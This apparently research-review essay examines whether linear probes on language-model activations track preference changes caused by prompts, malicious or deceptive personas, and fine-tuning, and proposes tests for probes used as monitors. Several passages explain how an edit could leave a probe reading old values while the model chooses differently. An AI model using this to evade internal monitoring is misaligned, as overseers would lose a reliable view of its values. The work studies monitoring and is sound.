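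Researchers could isolate the effect of the number of entries by compressing the large model's activations into 2,048 random combinations of their entries and refitting the probe. If its accuracy barely fell, the number of entries could not explain the difference between the models. This test needs no new choices and no further runs of the model, but neither group reports running it.

A third possibility is that larger models represent the described events better. To predict how a model ranks the outcome "The Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2% to combat inflation" against a kayak, a probe needs an activation that reflects more than the presence of words about money. A small model may not compute much more than that, in which case its own choices would also be crude.

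To test whether the small model's low score comes from its activations or its inconsistent choices, researchers could train a probe on its activations to predict the large model's utilities. Both models' activations would then be tested against the same reliable target. A low score would mean that the small model's activations lack the necessary information. If the score was high, the small model's inconsistent choices would be the likelier cause of its original low score.

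The forum post's controls with pretrained Gemma and a small text encoder come close to this design because they kept the finished Gemma assistant's utilities as the target. Probes on either model scored well below probes on the assistant's own activations, so the source of the activations matters a great deal. But neither control varies model size within one family, and pretrained Gemma is the same size as the assistant.

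Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of larger models are more similar to one another, which could help a probe. They suggest that overlapping training data is a driving factor. If large models converge on widely shared judgements, a good description of an event may be enough to predict its utility, even if the activation contains nothing specific to the model's own preferences. The swap could not rule this out. To do so, researchers would have to test the probes on the options about which two large models disagree, because a probe that had learned only the shared judgements would fail on those.

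The last explanation is that larger models have a more explicit valuation, meaning an internal quantity that reflects how strongly the model favours an option and affects its choice. Testing this requires changing the model's preference for an option while keeping the option's text fixed, to see whether the probe's prediction changes too. It also requires altering the quantity directly to see whether the choice changes. Doing both in models of different sizes would show whether the valuation becomes more explicit with size.

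Gilg and colleagues probed and steered both Gemma and Qwen. Qwen's utilities were easier to predict than Gemma's, but steering had little effect on its choices. When a prompt told the models to adopt a malicious persona, the probe's ranking of harmful and harmless content reversed on Gemma in one of the tests, while on Qwen the scores for the two only moved closer together. Two models with different architectures can't establish a trend, but they show that a probe can correlate better with a model's utilities without the model representing value more explicitly.

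In their list of limitations, Gilg and colleagues raise the related possibility that a smaller model might represent the preferences of different personas along shared directions, while a larger one has room to keep them separate. If so, a larger model's utilities could be easier to extract with a new probe but harder to track with one fitted before the preferences changed. The size trend is not evidence either way, because all the probes behind it were fitted to the model they were tested on.

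### Choosing a layer before an edit

The choice of layer limits what a probe can reveal about a preference edit. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the weights after layer 20. For any given text, the activations up to layer 20 are the same as before, so an old probe at layer 10 must return its old scores, however much the model's choices have changed. Those unchanged scores are therefore not evidence that the old preferences survived the edit. Fine-tuning often changes earlier layers too, but the scores from a probe close to the input can still understate how much the preferences changed.

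A probe refitted at layer 10 could still predict the new utilities from the unchanged activations. If the edit made the model favour maths over fiction, those activations would still distinguish the two, and the probe's new weights could give maths the higher utility. The old and refitted probes would then predict different utilities from identical activations. So a refitted probe's accuracy at an early layer is not evidence that the model has formed a new valuation there.

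Layers 28 to 34 are a sensible place to probe Gemma, because utilities are most readable there and copying the closing marker's activation in this range changes the choice. Probes from neighbouring layers also agree, so the comparison should still work if an edit moves the relevant computation by a layer or two. A probe at layer 50 is nearly as accurate before an edit, but its failure afterwards would be harder to interpret, because the edit might have changed only activations that no longer influence the choice.

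It is also best to choose the layer before the edit, or to report results for all layers. Finding the layer where an old probe does best on the edited model requires the new utilities, which someone using the probe to avoid asking thousands of new questions would not have. The best layer's score therefore overstates how well the probe would work in practice.

A report of the old probe's score on the edited model should also give its score on the original model. Mazeika and colleagues edited the preferences of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their probes made more errors in models of about that size than in models of around 70 billion parameters. If an old probe did badly on the edited model, that could be partly because it was never very accurate.

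## Whether the probe follows preferences changed by a prompt

A probe that only detects what an option is about cannot follow a change in the model's preferences. The tests described so far cannot fully rule out this kind of probe, because those preferences stayed the same throughout.

The simplest way to change a model's preferences is with a prompt. If "You hate cheese" precedes a task about cheese, the model chooses differently, but its weights stay the same and its activations differ only because it has processed the extra text. A probe that failed here would be unlikely to work after fine-tuning, which changes the weights as well. Success would be less conclusive, because the new preference is written in the prompt and the probe might respond to those words. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, can process exactly the same text as the original model and still choose differently.

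### Stated likes and dislikes

Gilg and colleagues began with prompts such as "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese". The earlier forum post, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, describes a test on eight subjects that were new to the probe, including cats, gardening and rainy weather. Each subject had a positive prompt, a negative prompt and six tasks about it. For each task, the researchers measured how much the prompt changed Gemma's probability of choosing the task and how much it changed the probe's score. The two changes correlated at about 0.95 on tasks about the prompt's subject and at 0.65 over all tasks, including unrelated ones.

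Half of the prompts push choices up and half push them down, so a probe that detected only the direction of the push could still reach a correlation of 0.95. It would do so if the sizes of the changes in choice probability had a standard deviation of a third of their mean. The result is therefore good evidence that the probe's score moves in the right direction, but weaker evidence that it moves by the right amount.

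The forum post also describes a test that doesn't have this weakness. The researchers repeated the full set of forced choices under each prompt and fitted new utilities, which correlated at only 0.11 with the old ones. This is the utility-correlation baseline, the score a probe would get if it predicted the old utilities perfectly and didn't respond to the change at all. The old probe scored 0.63 on activations from the prompted model and put 66% of pairs in the right order. It clearly tracked much of the change, though it predicted the new utilities less well than it had predicted the old ones (0.86).

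In a harder version, the prompt concerned a subject and the task combined it with an unrelated activity, as in a maths problem about cheese. Gemma likes maths, so "You hate cheese" conflicts with an existing preference. Gilg and colleagues found that the changes in score and in choice still correlated at 0.86 on the targeted tasks. They then wrote prompts that gave opposite attitudes to the subject and the activity, such as loving cheese and finding maths tedious, or the reverse. Over 48 such conditions, the correlation was 0.88. When they refitted the utilities under these prompts, the old utilities predicted the new ones fairly well, because the model still liked maths, but the probe predicted them better.

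The smallest change was to one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. For example, one version ended with "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI", and another called the same talks painfully dull. The probe scored 50 tasks under both versions, and the task the sentence concerned ranked first for change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. By chance, it would be expected to rank first less than once on either model. In the four misses on Gemma it came second, behind a similar task, and both misses on Qwen involved the same maths problem. Over all 50 tasks, changes in score correlated with changes in choice at 0.62 on Gemma and 0.63 on Qwen, so the probe was much better at finding the targeted task than at tracking small shifts in the others.

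### Characters with other values

A prompt can also change preferences by giving the model a persona to play. Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was Damien Kross, who enjoys other people's suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They then scored about 500 harmful texts and a harmless rewrite of each with a probe trained on the Assistant, their name for the model without a persona prompt. At the end of a reply they had written for the model, the average difference between the scores (harmful minus harmless) rose from −4.52 without the persona to +1.15 with it.

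The gap reversed sign but was only a quarter as large as before. As a control, the researchers gave the same persona prompts to the text encoder from their earlier comparison, and its probe showed no reversal. The prompt's wording alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the reversal, at least not in a form that a linear probe can extract from this encoder.

The reversal was also confined to one place. At the end of the user's message on both models, and at the end of the reply on Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign. A smaller gap does not by itself show that the preference reversed, because the gap also shrank under a persona called Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences, and Aura still ranked harmful requests among its least preferred tasks.

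The gap changed sign more fully with true and false statements. A prompt describing a compulsive liar disgusted by accuracy moved Gemma's gap from 1.9 standard deviations in favour of true statements to 1.84 in favour of false ones. Qwen's scores moved less. With political statements, Qwen's gap reversed cleanly between a Democratic and a Republican persona, while Gemma's was large under the Democratic persona and close to zero under the Republican one.

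### Using one persona's probe on another

These comparisons use average scores for groups of texts. To test whether a probe can recover a persona's whole set of preferences, Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's utilities for 6,000 tasks as the Assistant and as six personas: Kross, Aura, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. They chose the six from a larger set so that their preferences would differ, and no two of the seven sets of utilities correlated above 0.51. They trained a probe on each persona and applied it to activations produced under every other persona's prompt.

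Kross is the most informative case because his utilities correlated negatively with the Assistant's, at −0.146. A probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences would therefore do worse than chance at predicting his. The Assistant's probe correlated with his utilities at +0.243, so it does follow the change in preferences, but only weakly. If scores and utilities both follow bell curves, the probe orders about 58% of random pairs correctly, compared with 45% for the Assistant's own utilities.

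All 42 combinations of probe and target beat their utility-correlation baselines, with an average correlation of about 0.44. A probe's accuracy on its own persona poorly predicted how well it transferred. The contrarian's probe transferred best despite being the least accurate on its own persona, and the slacker's probe transferred worst despite being the most accurate. Transfer could also depend on direction. The correlations in the two directions between Kross and the mathematician differed by 0.45.

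Gilg and colleagues then examined what the probes were predicting when they got the target persona's utilities wrong. Across the 30 combinations of training and target personas that didn't involve the Assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the target persona's utilities and 0.674 with the training persona's. The predictions still favored the training persona after the researchers statistically controlled for the target's utilities. The correlation with the Assistant's utilities was lower, at 0.375, which counts against the idea that the probes detect the Assistant's preferences whichever persona the model adopts.

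A rough calculation shows how strong the bias is. Suppose that, with both sets of utilities on the same scale,

prediction = a × (training persona's utility) + b × (target persona's utility) + noise

and that the two sets correlate at 0.2, which is plausible because most pairs of personas correlated weakly and positively. The average correlations then imply that a is about 0.61 and b about 0.31, so the old preferences count roughly twice as much as the new ones. A probe can therefore beat the utility-correlation baseline and still mostly return the preferences it was trained on. Anyone testing an old probe on an edited model should compare its predictions with both sets of utilities.

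The result for Kross also seems to depend on the set-up. In the forum post, a probe trained on the Assistant correlated with Kross's utilities at −0.16. Both studies used at least 1,000 tasks, so sampling error can't explain the difference from +0.243. The two probes came from adjacent layers, but their tokens and training sets differed. The post's probe did much better on a down-to-earth Midwesterner (0.74) and a lover of beauty (0.73), whose preferences were presumably closer to the Assistant's. A probe trained on a villain persona predicted Kross's utilities at 0.68, so Gemma's activations contained information that the Assistant's probe didn't capture.

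Gilg and colleagues have also become more cautious in their claims. In one abstract, they called the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In a later version, they claim only that some preference information transfers between the prompted personas they tested, and they add that transfer to personas trained into a model's weights has limits.

The weights of the seven probes point in very different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31. Probes with dissimilar weights can still make similar predictions, so this alone doesn't show that the personas use different representations. However, *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports that the directions extracted from a model for traits such as assertiveness changed when it moved from its default assistant to other personas. These changes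 corresponded to differences in how the model behaved under steering and in how well the probes worked. The paper concludes that probes may get worse as a model moves away from its standard persona, which is when monitoring is most needed.

### Adding and removing the direction

The steering experiment that moved Gemma's choices from about 1% to about 99% suggests that the model uses the quantity the probe measures. The shifts alone don't show this, because a probe could follow them even if the model didn't use that quantity. Gilg and colleagues steered 150 pairs of tasks at layer 23, with a strength of up to 6% of the activation's typical length. When they steered only one of the two tasks, the swing was about 50 percentage points. They chose the 6% limit after looking at the results for these pairs, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but a swing of this size doesn't depend on that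 choice.

Steering was far weaker in the forum post, shifting choices by about 17 points on pairs where the model was already undecided. A random direction had no measurable effect. The forum post used a probe from layer 31, while the later paper found that steering works best between layers 17 and 26. This difference in layers probably explains much of the improvement.

The Assistant's direction also controlled choices under every persona that Gilg and colleagues tested, with the probability again approaching 1 at the strongest setting. Steering was much more uniform across personas than the probe's predictions would suggest. The direction predicts Kross's preferences at only 0.243 but can still control his choices almost completely, so successful steering under a new persona doesn't guarantee that the probe will give accurate scores for that persona.

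Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports a similar effect with directions for emotions. Their activation strength predicted which of 64 activities Claude preferred, and adding one of these directions while the model read an option shifted its preference for that option. The result on Gemma is therefore less likely to be specific to one model or one way of finding directions.

The effect did not carry over to Qwen. Gilg and colleagues tried six layers, and the largest swing was 6 points, compared with 94 on Gemma at the same relative strength. Raising the strength up to fortyfold gave swings between 5 and 17 points, with no clear trend. The pilot used only ten pairs, which is too few to measure a small effect but enough to rule out one as large as Gemma's.

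Even on Gemma, removing the probe's direction changed hardly any choices, including at layer 23, where steering works best. Removing a random direction had a larger effect, leaving between 75% and 96% of choices unchanged. Removing a single direction can therefore change choices, which favours the explanation, also preferred by Gilg and colleagues, that many directions contribute to the choice. Under this explanation, steering along the probe's direction affects Gemma's choices, but removing it has little effect because the other directions remain.

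Other directions also carry information about prompted preferences. After deleting the first probe's direction, Gilg and colleagues trained further probes, which generalised poorly to new topics. But on 20 persona prompts, the second probe followed the personas' utilities almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. A third reached about 0.50 on personas with positive values but only 0.16 on prompts that inverted the model's usual preferences. Generalising to new topics and following a changed preference are therefore partly separate, and a probe chosen for the first may not be the best at the second.

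After a preference edit, an old probe could fail without any visible sign. If fine-tuning changed the model's choices through other directions and left the probe's direction unchanged, the probe would keep returning the old utilities. The experiments on prompts suggest this is possible but don't show that it happens.

### What else the direction might mark

A direction that predicts and changes choices may not represent how much the model values an option. One commenter on the forum post suggested that the direction might instead mark whatever is likely to appear in the answer or be the focus of the text that follows. In that case, choosing a task would be no different from any other text completion, such as picking one of two statements about Abraham Lincoln.

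The post's author replied that the probe is trained on prompts containing a single task, so it can't compare options or detect which one the model is about to name. This answers the simplest form of the objection. But each of those prompts asks the model to carry out the task, so the activation at the end of the prompt might reflect how readily the model will comply. That readiness would predict later choices well without being a valuation in any richer sense.

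The prompt experiments rule out one simple version of the idea, that the score rises for anything the context makes prominent. "You hate cheese" draws as much attention to cheese as "You adore cheese" does, yet the score falls. The two versions of the biography likewise mention the same subject. Steering provides weaker evidence here, because adding a direction to a task's tokens might make the model choose the task by making it more prominent, and subtracting the direction might do the opposite.

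The direction might also mark compliance with the persona prompt, in which case a high score would mean that the model has been told to like something. Gilg and colleagues give several replies, the strongest of which comes from steering. They could make Kross choose a helpful task over a harmful one by steering towards the helpful task. If steering along the direction increased obedience to the prompt, he should have moved towards the harmful task regardless of which task they steered towards.

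They also moved the persona prompt from the message containing the tasks to an earlier one. Steering still changed the probability of a choice from 10% to 90%, compared with 6% to 94% when the prompt and tasks were in the same message. This shows that the prompt need not be next to the tasks, though it was still part of the conversation. They also argue that "you love maths but you hate cheese" doesn't determine what to do with a maths problem about cheese, so the probe must follow how the model resolves the conflict. That is reasonable, but a measure of how well each task fits the prompt would also give such a problem an intermediate score.

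Some evidence counts against this. When Gilg and colleagues asked Kross open-ended questions about himself, steering along the direction raised a judge model's rating of his evilness from 3.14 to 4.9. The same steering left the Assistant's rating at about 1, the bottom of the scale. They interpret this as the steering amplifying whichever persona is active, which differs from obeying a prompt but may also differ from valuing an option more. They accept that their evidence does not rule out every explanation based on instruction following or task salience.

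Experiments on truth raise a similar problem. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The probe's scores flipped, so it now scored false answers as factual, and a probe for ethical answers flipped too. The researchers suggest that such directions may track which behaviour the model treats as correct, which in ordinary conversations coincides with being truthful or ethical.

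This explanation would also fit the compulsive liar in Gilg and colleagues' experiment, for whom a false statement is the correct one to make. Better probe training doesn't easily remove the reversal. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, and the opposite-day prompt no longer reversed the resulting direction. But when they replayed a conversation in which a model comes to claim consciousness, scores on questions about the model's own experience still flipped, while scores on general science questions stayed roughly stable.

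The direction might also mark agreement in general. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements about values and asked whether it supported them. At layer 28, projections onto the direction of greatest variance in the activations correlated at 0.892 with the model's answers. These projections also correlated at 0.964 with projections onto a direction for pleasant and unpleasant words, and at 0.995 with projections onto a direction for true and false claims about alphabetical order. Steering the model along this direction changed its choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on its choice between "apple" and "banana".

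Lu and colleagues studied a different model and found their direction by a different method, so it may not be the direction the preference probes use. But the probes of Gilg and colleagues also separate true from false statements, as one would expect if liking and agreement shared a direction. If they do, a probe trained before an edit might follow a change in what the model regards as right for its role, even without a persona prompt to comply with. It might also respond to an edit that changed which claims the model accepts but not its preferences between tasks.

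## What fine-tuning changes, and how to test an old probe on the new model

The fine-tuned model needs no persona prompt, so if an old probe gives the kayak a different utility in that model, the difference must come from the new weights. How likely such a difference is depends on what the training rewarded. Mazeika and colleagues published the full training objective for their preference edit, so it is a good worked example.

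### Training a model to agree with a citizen assembly

A citizen assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery, who try to reach agreement on a contentious issue. Mazeika and colleagues simulated one with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and used its votes to retrain the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each question, the larger model played six citizens, who each voted for one of two outcomes. The citizens' age, occupation, income and other details came from US census data, and the researchers made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability. If four of the six voted for the outcome labelled A, the smaller model's target probability of answering "A" was 4/6.

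The researchers used 373 outcomes, which form 69,378 possible pairs. They drew 12,746 questions from these, trained on 10,196 and kept 2,550 for testing. For a question with target probability p, the training minimised

−p log P("A") − (1 − p) log P("B")

where P("A") and P("B") are the probabilities the model gives to the two letters. Suppose the target is 67% and the model gives "A" a probability of 30% and "B" 70%. The loss is then 0.92. It falls to its minimum of 0.64 when the model gives "A" exactly 67%. The training therefore teaches the model how strongly to prefer an outcome as well as which one to prefer.

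A second term in the objective protects the model's other abilities. For a piece of general text x, it adds up the squared distance between the new and the old activations over all layers:

Σ |h_new(x) − h_old(x)|²

The general text came from Magpie-Pro-300k, a public collection of instructions. The researchers also froze the output head, the last set of weights in the model, which turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. With the output head frozen, the model will continue ordinary text as it did before if its final activations on that text stay the same.

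After two passes through the training questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of the held-out test questions, up from 73.2%. These questions apparently reused outcomes from training, where an average outcome appeared in about 55 questions, so the test mostly measures agreement on new pairs of familiar outcomes. The researchers also found that the edited model's utilities for US policy proposals had moved away from the cluster formed by other language models, which they take as evidence that the edit generalised.

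The two percentages put limits on how much the model's preferences changed. At least 17.4% of its test answers must have changed, since agreement rose by that much. At most 36.2% can have changed, which would happen if every earlier disagreement became an agreement and all the remaining disagreements were new. So the edited model still makes between 64% and 83% of its old choices. If the old and new utilities both follow bell curves, their correlation r is related to the share of pairs they put in the same order by

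share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. This gives a correlation between about 0.42 and 0.85. The estimate is rough because it ignores noise and tied votes, but it suggests that a probe which knew only the old preferences could still predict the new ones fairly well.

The assembly's votes can't substitute for the edited model's utilities. Six votes are a small sample. If 70% of all such citizens would prefer an outcome, six of them will give it a majority 74% of the time, tie 19% and vote against it 7%. A model trained on thousands of these votes may learn preferences that are smoother than the votes, and it still disagrees with the majority on 9.4% of test questions. Anyone testing a probe on the edited model would need to ask that model for its own choices and fit new utilities to them.

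Nobody seems to have published such a test for this edit. Mazeika and colleagues reported no probe on the edited model in either the first version of their paper, from February 2025, or the later NeurIPS version. The later version adds that the experiment shows that "utilities can be directly reshaped". That is true if utilities are a summary of the model's choices, but the researchers did not measure whether the model's internal representation of utility changed along with those choices.

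### What the training objective leaves alone

The first term of the objective depends only on the letter the model gives in answer to a comparison, so any internal change that produces the right probabilities would satisfy it equally well. The second term discourages changes to activations on ordinary text. A probe uses the activation from a single outcome description rather than a comparison. If the model processes "You receive a kayak" much as it processes other short messages, the penalty may hold that activation near its old value. An old probe would then keep returning the old utility even though the model now chooses differently. This is an inference from the objective, not a measured result.

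The model could easily treat an option in a forced-choice prompt differently from the same option described alone. A forced-choice prompt announces two options before listing them, so when the model reaches "You receive a kayak", its activations can already reflect that a comparison is coming. Training could therefore change how the model processes the kayak in a comparison and leave its processing of the lone description almost unchanged.

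The penalty is also smaller for changes that begin in later layers. A change that enters the residual stream at layer 10 of the model's 32 layers tends to persist to the end, so it is penalised at 23 layers, while the same change entering at layer 30 is penalised at only three. If the edit does affect ordinary text, the penalty is therefore lowest when the change occurs near the output, possibly after the layer at which a researcher has fitted a probe.

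Training on comparisons probably still changes the activations for lone descriptions to some extent, because the same weights process an outcome in both settings. The penalty also measures the total distance an activation moves, while a probe responds to movement in one direction. If this model's activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, moving an option by one standard deviation along the probe's direction would add only 1/4,096 of their total variance to the penalty. The penalty would barely discourage such a move, although nothing in the objective encourages it either.

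Other preference edits may not include a penalty on activations, and without one, this argument for an unchanged reading is weaker. The objective of each edit therefore matters when comparing results across edited models.

### How an edit changes a probe's reading

Call the probe's output for an option its reading. In the original model, an option with activation x has the reading w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b the constant. Suppose the edit changes the activation to x + δ, where δ can be different for every option. The old probe's new reading is

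w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ

The edit therefore changes the reading by exactly w·δ. An old probe follows the edit only if w·δ tracks the change in utility from one option to the next. If the kayak's utility falls by 3 and the horse's rises by 3, w·δ has to be about 6 lower for the kayak than for the horse. (Because utilities have no fixed unit, the new readings could also be a stretched or compressed copy of the new utilities.)

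Only the part of δ that lies along w changes the probe's readings. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a change in a random direction typically has about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. An edit can therefore move activations far and barely change the readings, while a much smaller change along w could reverse the ranking. The distance the activations moved does not show whether the old probe still works.

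A shift that is the same for every option moves all the readings by the same amount, so it also preserves their ranking and their correlation with any set of utilities. Forced choices depend only on differences between utilities, so a common shift could not show up in the new elicited utilities. It can still mislead someone who relies on absolute readings, such as someone who assumes the model likes every option with a reading above zero.

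If researchers fitted a probe to rescaled activations, they need to keep the original model's means and variances to test it unchanged. Recalculating these on the edited model would partly refit the probe, because it would remove any shift common to all the activations and change the relative weights of their entries.

The model's preferences can also change without any change in the activations the probe uses. As a simplification, suppose later layers compute the strength of a preference as m·x, with their own weights m. After the edit they compute m′·(x + δ), so the preference changes by

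m′·δ + (m′ − m)·x

The first part comes from the changed activation, and the second comes from later layers using the old activation differently. The old probe can detect only the first part, and only to the extent that δ lies along w.

### Four edits that lead to the same choices

For example, a model might assign utilities of 2 to receiving a kayak, 1 to receiving a coffee mug, −1 to receiving a horse, and −2 to spending three hours translating legal documents. If an edit swaps the utilities of the kayak and the horse, the horse becomes the favourite and the new utilities are (−1, 1, 2, −2), in the same order. Both sets have a mean of zero and a sum of squares of 10, and the products of the old and new utilities sum to −2 + 1 − 2 + 4 = 1, so the correlation between them is 1/10, or 0.10.

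Suppose each activation has two entries. In the original model, the first entry equals the utility and the second is zero. The probe has weights (1, 0), so it returns the old utilities. The table shows what the same probe would return after four edits, each of which makes the model choose according to the new utilities.

| Where the edit acts | Change in reading | New reading | Correlation with old utilities | Correlation with new utilities |
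|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the probe's direction | −3, 0, 3, 0 | −1, 1, 2, −2 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Common shift along that direction | −3, −3, −3, −3 | −1, −2, −4, −5 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Along another axis | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Only where the answer is formed | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

If the edit acts along the probe's direction, the first entry changes to the new utilities, and the old probe's output fully matches them. The probe remains useful after only this one of the four edits.

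A common shift makes all four readings negative, which could be mistaken for a sign that the model now dislikes everything. Because the shift leaves the ranking unchanged, it can't explain the new choices, so the edit must also have changed something that the probe doesn't measure, such as the weights of later layers.

If the edit acts along another axis, the second entry changes from zero to −3, 0, 3 and 0, and later layers add the two entries to get the new utilities. The old probe cannot detect this change because it gives the second entry a weight of zero, but a refitted probe could use that entry.

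In the last case, fine-tuning does not change the model's activations when it reads a description of one option alone. The new preferences appear only when the model compares two options, perhaps at the final tokens before it answers. The citizen-assembly objective seems most likely to produce this kind of edit, or a mixture that includes it.

The last three cases have the same two correlations, so researchers would need other measurements to tell them apart. If every reading had shifted by the same amount, the average reading would show it. Comparing the two models' activations for each description on its own would show whether they changed along another axis or not at all. To see whether the new preferences exist only in the trained format, researchers could ask the edited model to answer "1" or "2", or to name its choice in a sentence. If the old preferences returned, the edit would be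 closely tied to the letters "A" and "B".

In the unedited Gemma, the choice doesn't depend much on the labels. When Gilg and colleagues copied the closing marker's activation from one prompt to another, the pick changed about 84% of the time if the options in the receiving prompt were labelled A and B, and about 75% of the time if they were labelled 1 and 2. But if a model has been trained on thousands of questions with the same two letters, its choices might depend more on the letters.

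Mazeika and colleagues report one result from outside the trained format. On open-ended questions, the model named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before the edit and 30.0% of the time after it. They conclude that the model still largely uses its utilities. The edit could have changed preferences throughout the model, but the result is also compatible with open-ended answers that hardly changed, because some options could have the highest utility both before and after the edit. Checking the answers to questions where the highest-utility option changed would distinguish between these explanations.

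Real edits may fall between the cases in the table. If the readings moved exactly halfway towards the new utilities, they would be (0.5, 1, 0.5, −2) and would correlate at 0.74 with both the old and new utilities. An edit could also disturb the probe's direction in a way unrelated to preferences. For example, readings of (−3, 5, −3, 1) would have zero correlation with either set of utilities, so the probe would be useless for both.

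### Scoring the old probe four ways

A single correlation between the old probe's readings and the new utilities has too many possible explanations. A better test applies the probe to activations from both models and compares each set of readings with both sets of utilities.

| | Scored against old utilities | Scored against new utilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Old activations** | Accuracy before the edit | Match with the new preferences before the edit had any effect |
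| **New activations** | How well the probe still returns the old preferences | How well the probe predicts the new preferences |

The researcher runs each option alone through the original and the edited model, and reads the activation at the same layer and token in both. The options should be ones the probe was not trained on, since it may have fitted the errors in their old utilities. Collecting the activations for the 373 outcomes in the citizen-assembly edit would take only 746 short runs, far fewer than the new forced choices.

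If the probe tracks the edited preferences, its readings on the new model's activations will correlate more strongly with the new utilities than with the old ones. If it still tracks the old preferences, its readings will correlate with the old utilities about as well as they did before the edit. Low correlations with both sets suggest either that the probe's direction no longer represents utility after training or that the probe was never accurate. Its correlation with the old utilities on the old model's activations helps distinguish these two explanations.

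The most informative comparison is between the two scores in the right-hand column. Both use the same probe and the same new utilities, and only the activations differ, so any improvement from the old activations to the new ones must be due to the edit's effect on the activations. If there is no improvement, the new activations are no more useful to the probe than the old ones.

Training in general could also cause a drop in the bottom row, whatever happened to the preferences. To measure this, researchers could fine-tune a second copy of the original model on ordinary instructions for the same number of steps and apply the old probe to it. If the probe lost as much accuracy on this copy, the preference edit would not be the cause.

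Mazeika and colleagues raise a separate problem with comparing utilities between models. An outcome description leaves the rest of the world unstated, so each model judges it against its own assumptions. A model that already believes cancer has been cured may give "cancer has been cured" a low utility. They found little such distortion in practice. Still, an edit that changed these beliefs could change the model's utilities without changing its values, and a probe that followed those utilities would be tracking the change in belief.

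### What the utility-correlation baseline misses

Gilg and colleagues use a simpler standard. The old probe has to beat the utility-correlation baseline, which is the correlation between the old and new utilities. They write that the accuracy of a probe that tracked only the old preferences "would be bounded by the Assistant–target utility correlation". They developed this argument for personas set by prompts, and also use the baseline for models with a fine-tuned character.

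The argument works if the probe's readings equal the old utilities, but real probes make errors, and those errors may happen to agree with the new preferences. Take the four outcomes again and suppose the old probe gives readings of (1.4, 1, −0.4, −2) on the edited model. These correlate at 0.97 with the old utilities and at 0.33 with the new ones, and the second figure is well above the baseline of 0.10. The edit may have moved a perfect probe's readings a fifth of the way towards the new utilities. Or it may not have changed the readings at all, because an imperfect probe that slightly underrated the kayak and overrated the horse could have given the same readings on the original model.

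The baseline is 0.10 under both explanations, but correlating the old probe's readings on the old activations with the new utilities distinguishes them. This correlation is 0.10 if the probe was perfect before the edit and 0.33 if it already made these errors. Gilg and colleagues do not report this control. For their prompted personas, it would need no new runs of the model, because they already have the Assistant's activations and every persona's utilities for the same tasks.

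Helpful errors of this kind can have a systematic cause. Suppose that an option's utility in any model is the sum of a shared part, such as how pleasant or harmless the option is, and a part specific to that model. Suppose also that these parts are independent and have equal variance, and that a probe has learned only the shared part. The old and new utilities then correlate at 0.50, but the probe correlates with the new utilities at 1/√2, or about 0.71, so it beats the baseline without responding to the edit.

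Measurement noise has the same effect. Even if fine-tuning changed nothing, a probe that knew the true utilities would correlate better with a second measurement of them than the first measurement does, so it would beat the baseline. Dividing the baseline by √R, where R is again the correlation between two repeat measurements, corrects it for noise in the old utilities. (Noise in the new utilities lowers the baseline and the probe's score alike.)

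This correction is small when the utilities are well measured. Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's utilities on 200 tasks with and without the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and the two sets of utilities correlated at 0.975. If the prompt changed nothing, R is 0.975, and the correction would raise a baseline of 0.50 only to about 0.51. An R of 0.6 would raise it to 0.65, so noise could matter a lot for small models or models that refuse many tasks.

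### How far errors could explain a result

The probe's accuracy on the old utilities limits how much its errors can help. Let a be the correlation between the old probe's original readings and the old utilities, and let ρ be the correlation between the old and new utilities. The correlation between the original readings and the new utilities must then lie in the range

aρ ± √((1 − a²)(1 − ρ²))

For the Assistant's probe on Gemma, a is 0.867, and for the malicious persona Damien Kross, ρ is −0.146, which gives a range of −0.62 to 0.37. The probe's actual correlation with Kross's utilities, 0.243, is within that range, so the probe could in principle have reached that score on activations produced without Kross's prompt.

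This is unlikely, because the probe's errors would have to correlate at about 0.75 with the part of Kross's utilities that the Assistant's utilities don't explain. Some of those errors are noise in the Assistant's measured utilities, which can't help predict Kross's utilities. So even without the control, the result for Kross is still good evidence that the readings changed with the persona.

The evidence is weaker when the old and new preferences are similar. When ρ is 0.45, roughly the highest correlation between the Assistant and any of the six personas, the same probe can beat the baseline if its errors correlate at only about 0.13 with the unexplained part. This could easily happen if the probe slightly overweights a shared preference. Beating the baseline for every persona is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, and the size of the margin matters more than the number of successes.

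The baseline can also be too strict for a mild edit. Suppose the old and new utilities correlate at 0.85, the upper end of the estimate for the citizen-assembly edit, and the old probe's predictions correlated with the old utilities at 0.80. If the probe followed the edit completely and stayed just as accurate, it would correlate with the new utilities at 0.80, which is still below the baseline of 0.85. On the old activations, the same probe would correlate with the new utilities at about 0.80 × 0.85, or 0.68, if its errors were unrelated to the edit. The rise from 0.68 to 0.80 would show that the probe had followed the edit.

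### Testing the change itself

The identity for w·δ also suggests a more direct test. After putting the old and new utilities on the same scale, researchers can subtract each option's old reading from its new one and correlate the differences with the changes in utility. The subtraction removes any error that the probe makes equally on both models, including the kind that can inflate a comparison with the baseline. Gilg and colleagues compared changes in reading with changes in choice for prompts such as "You hate cheese", and the same method would work for a fine-tuned model.

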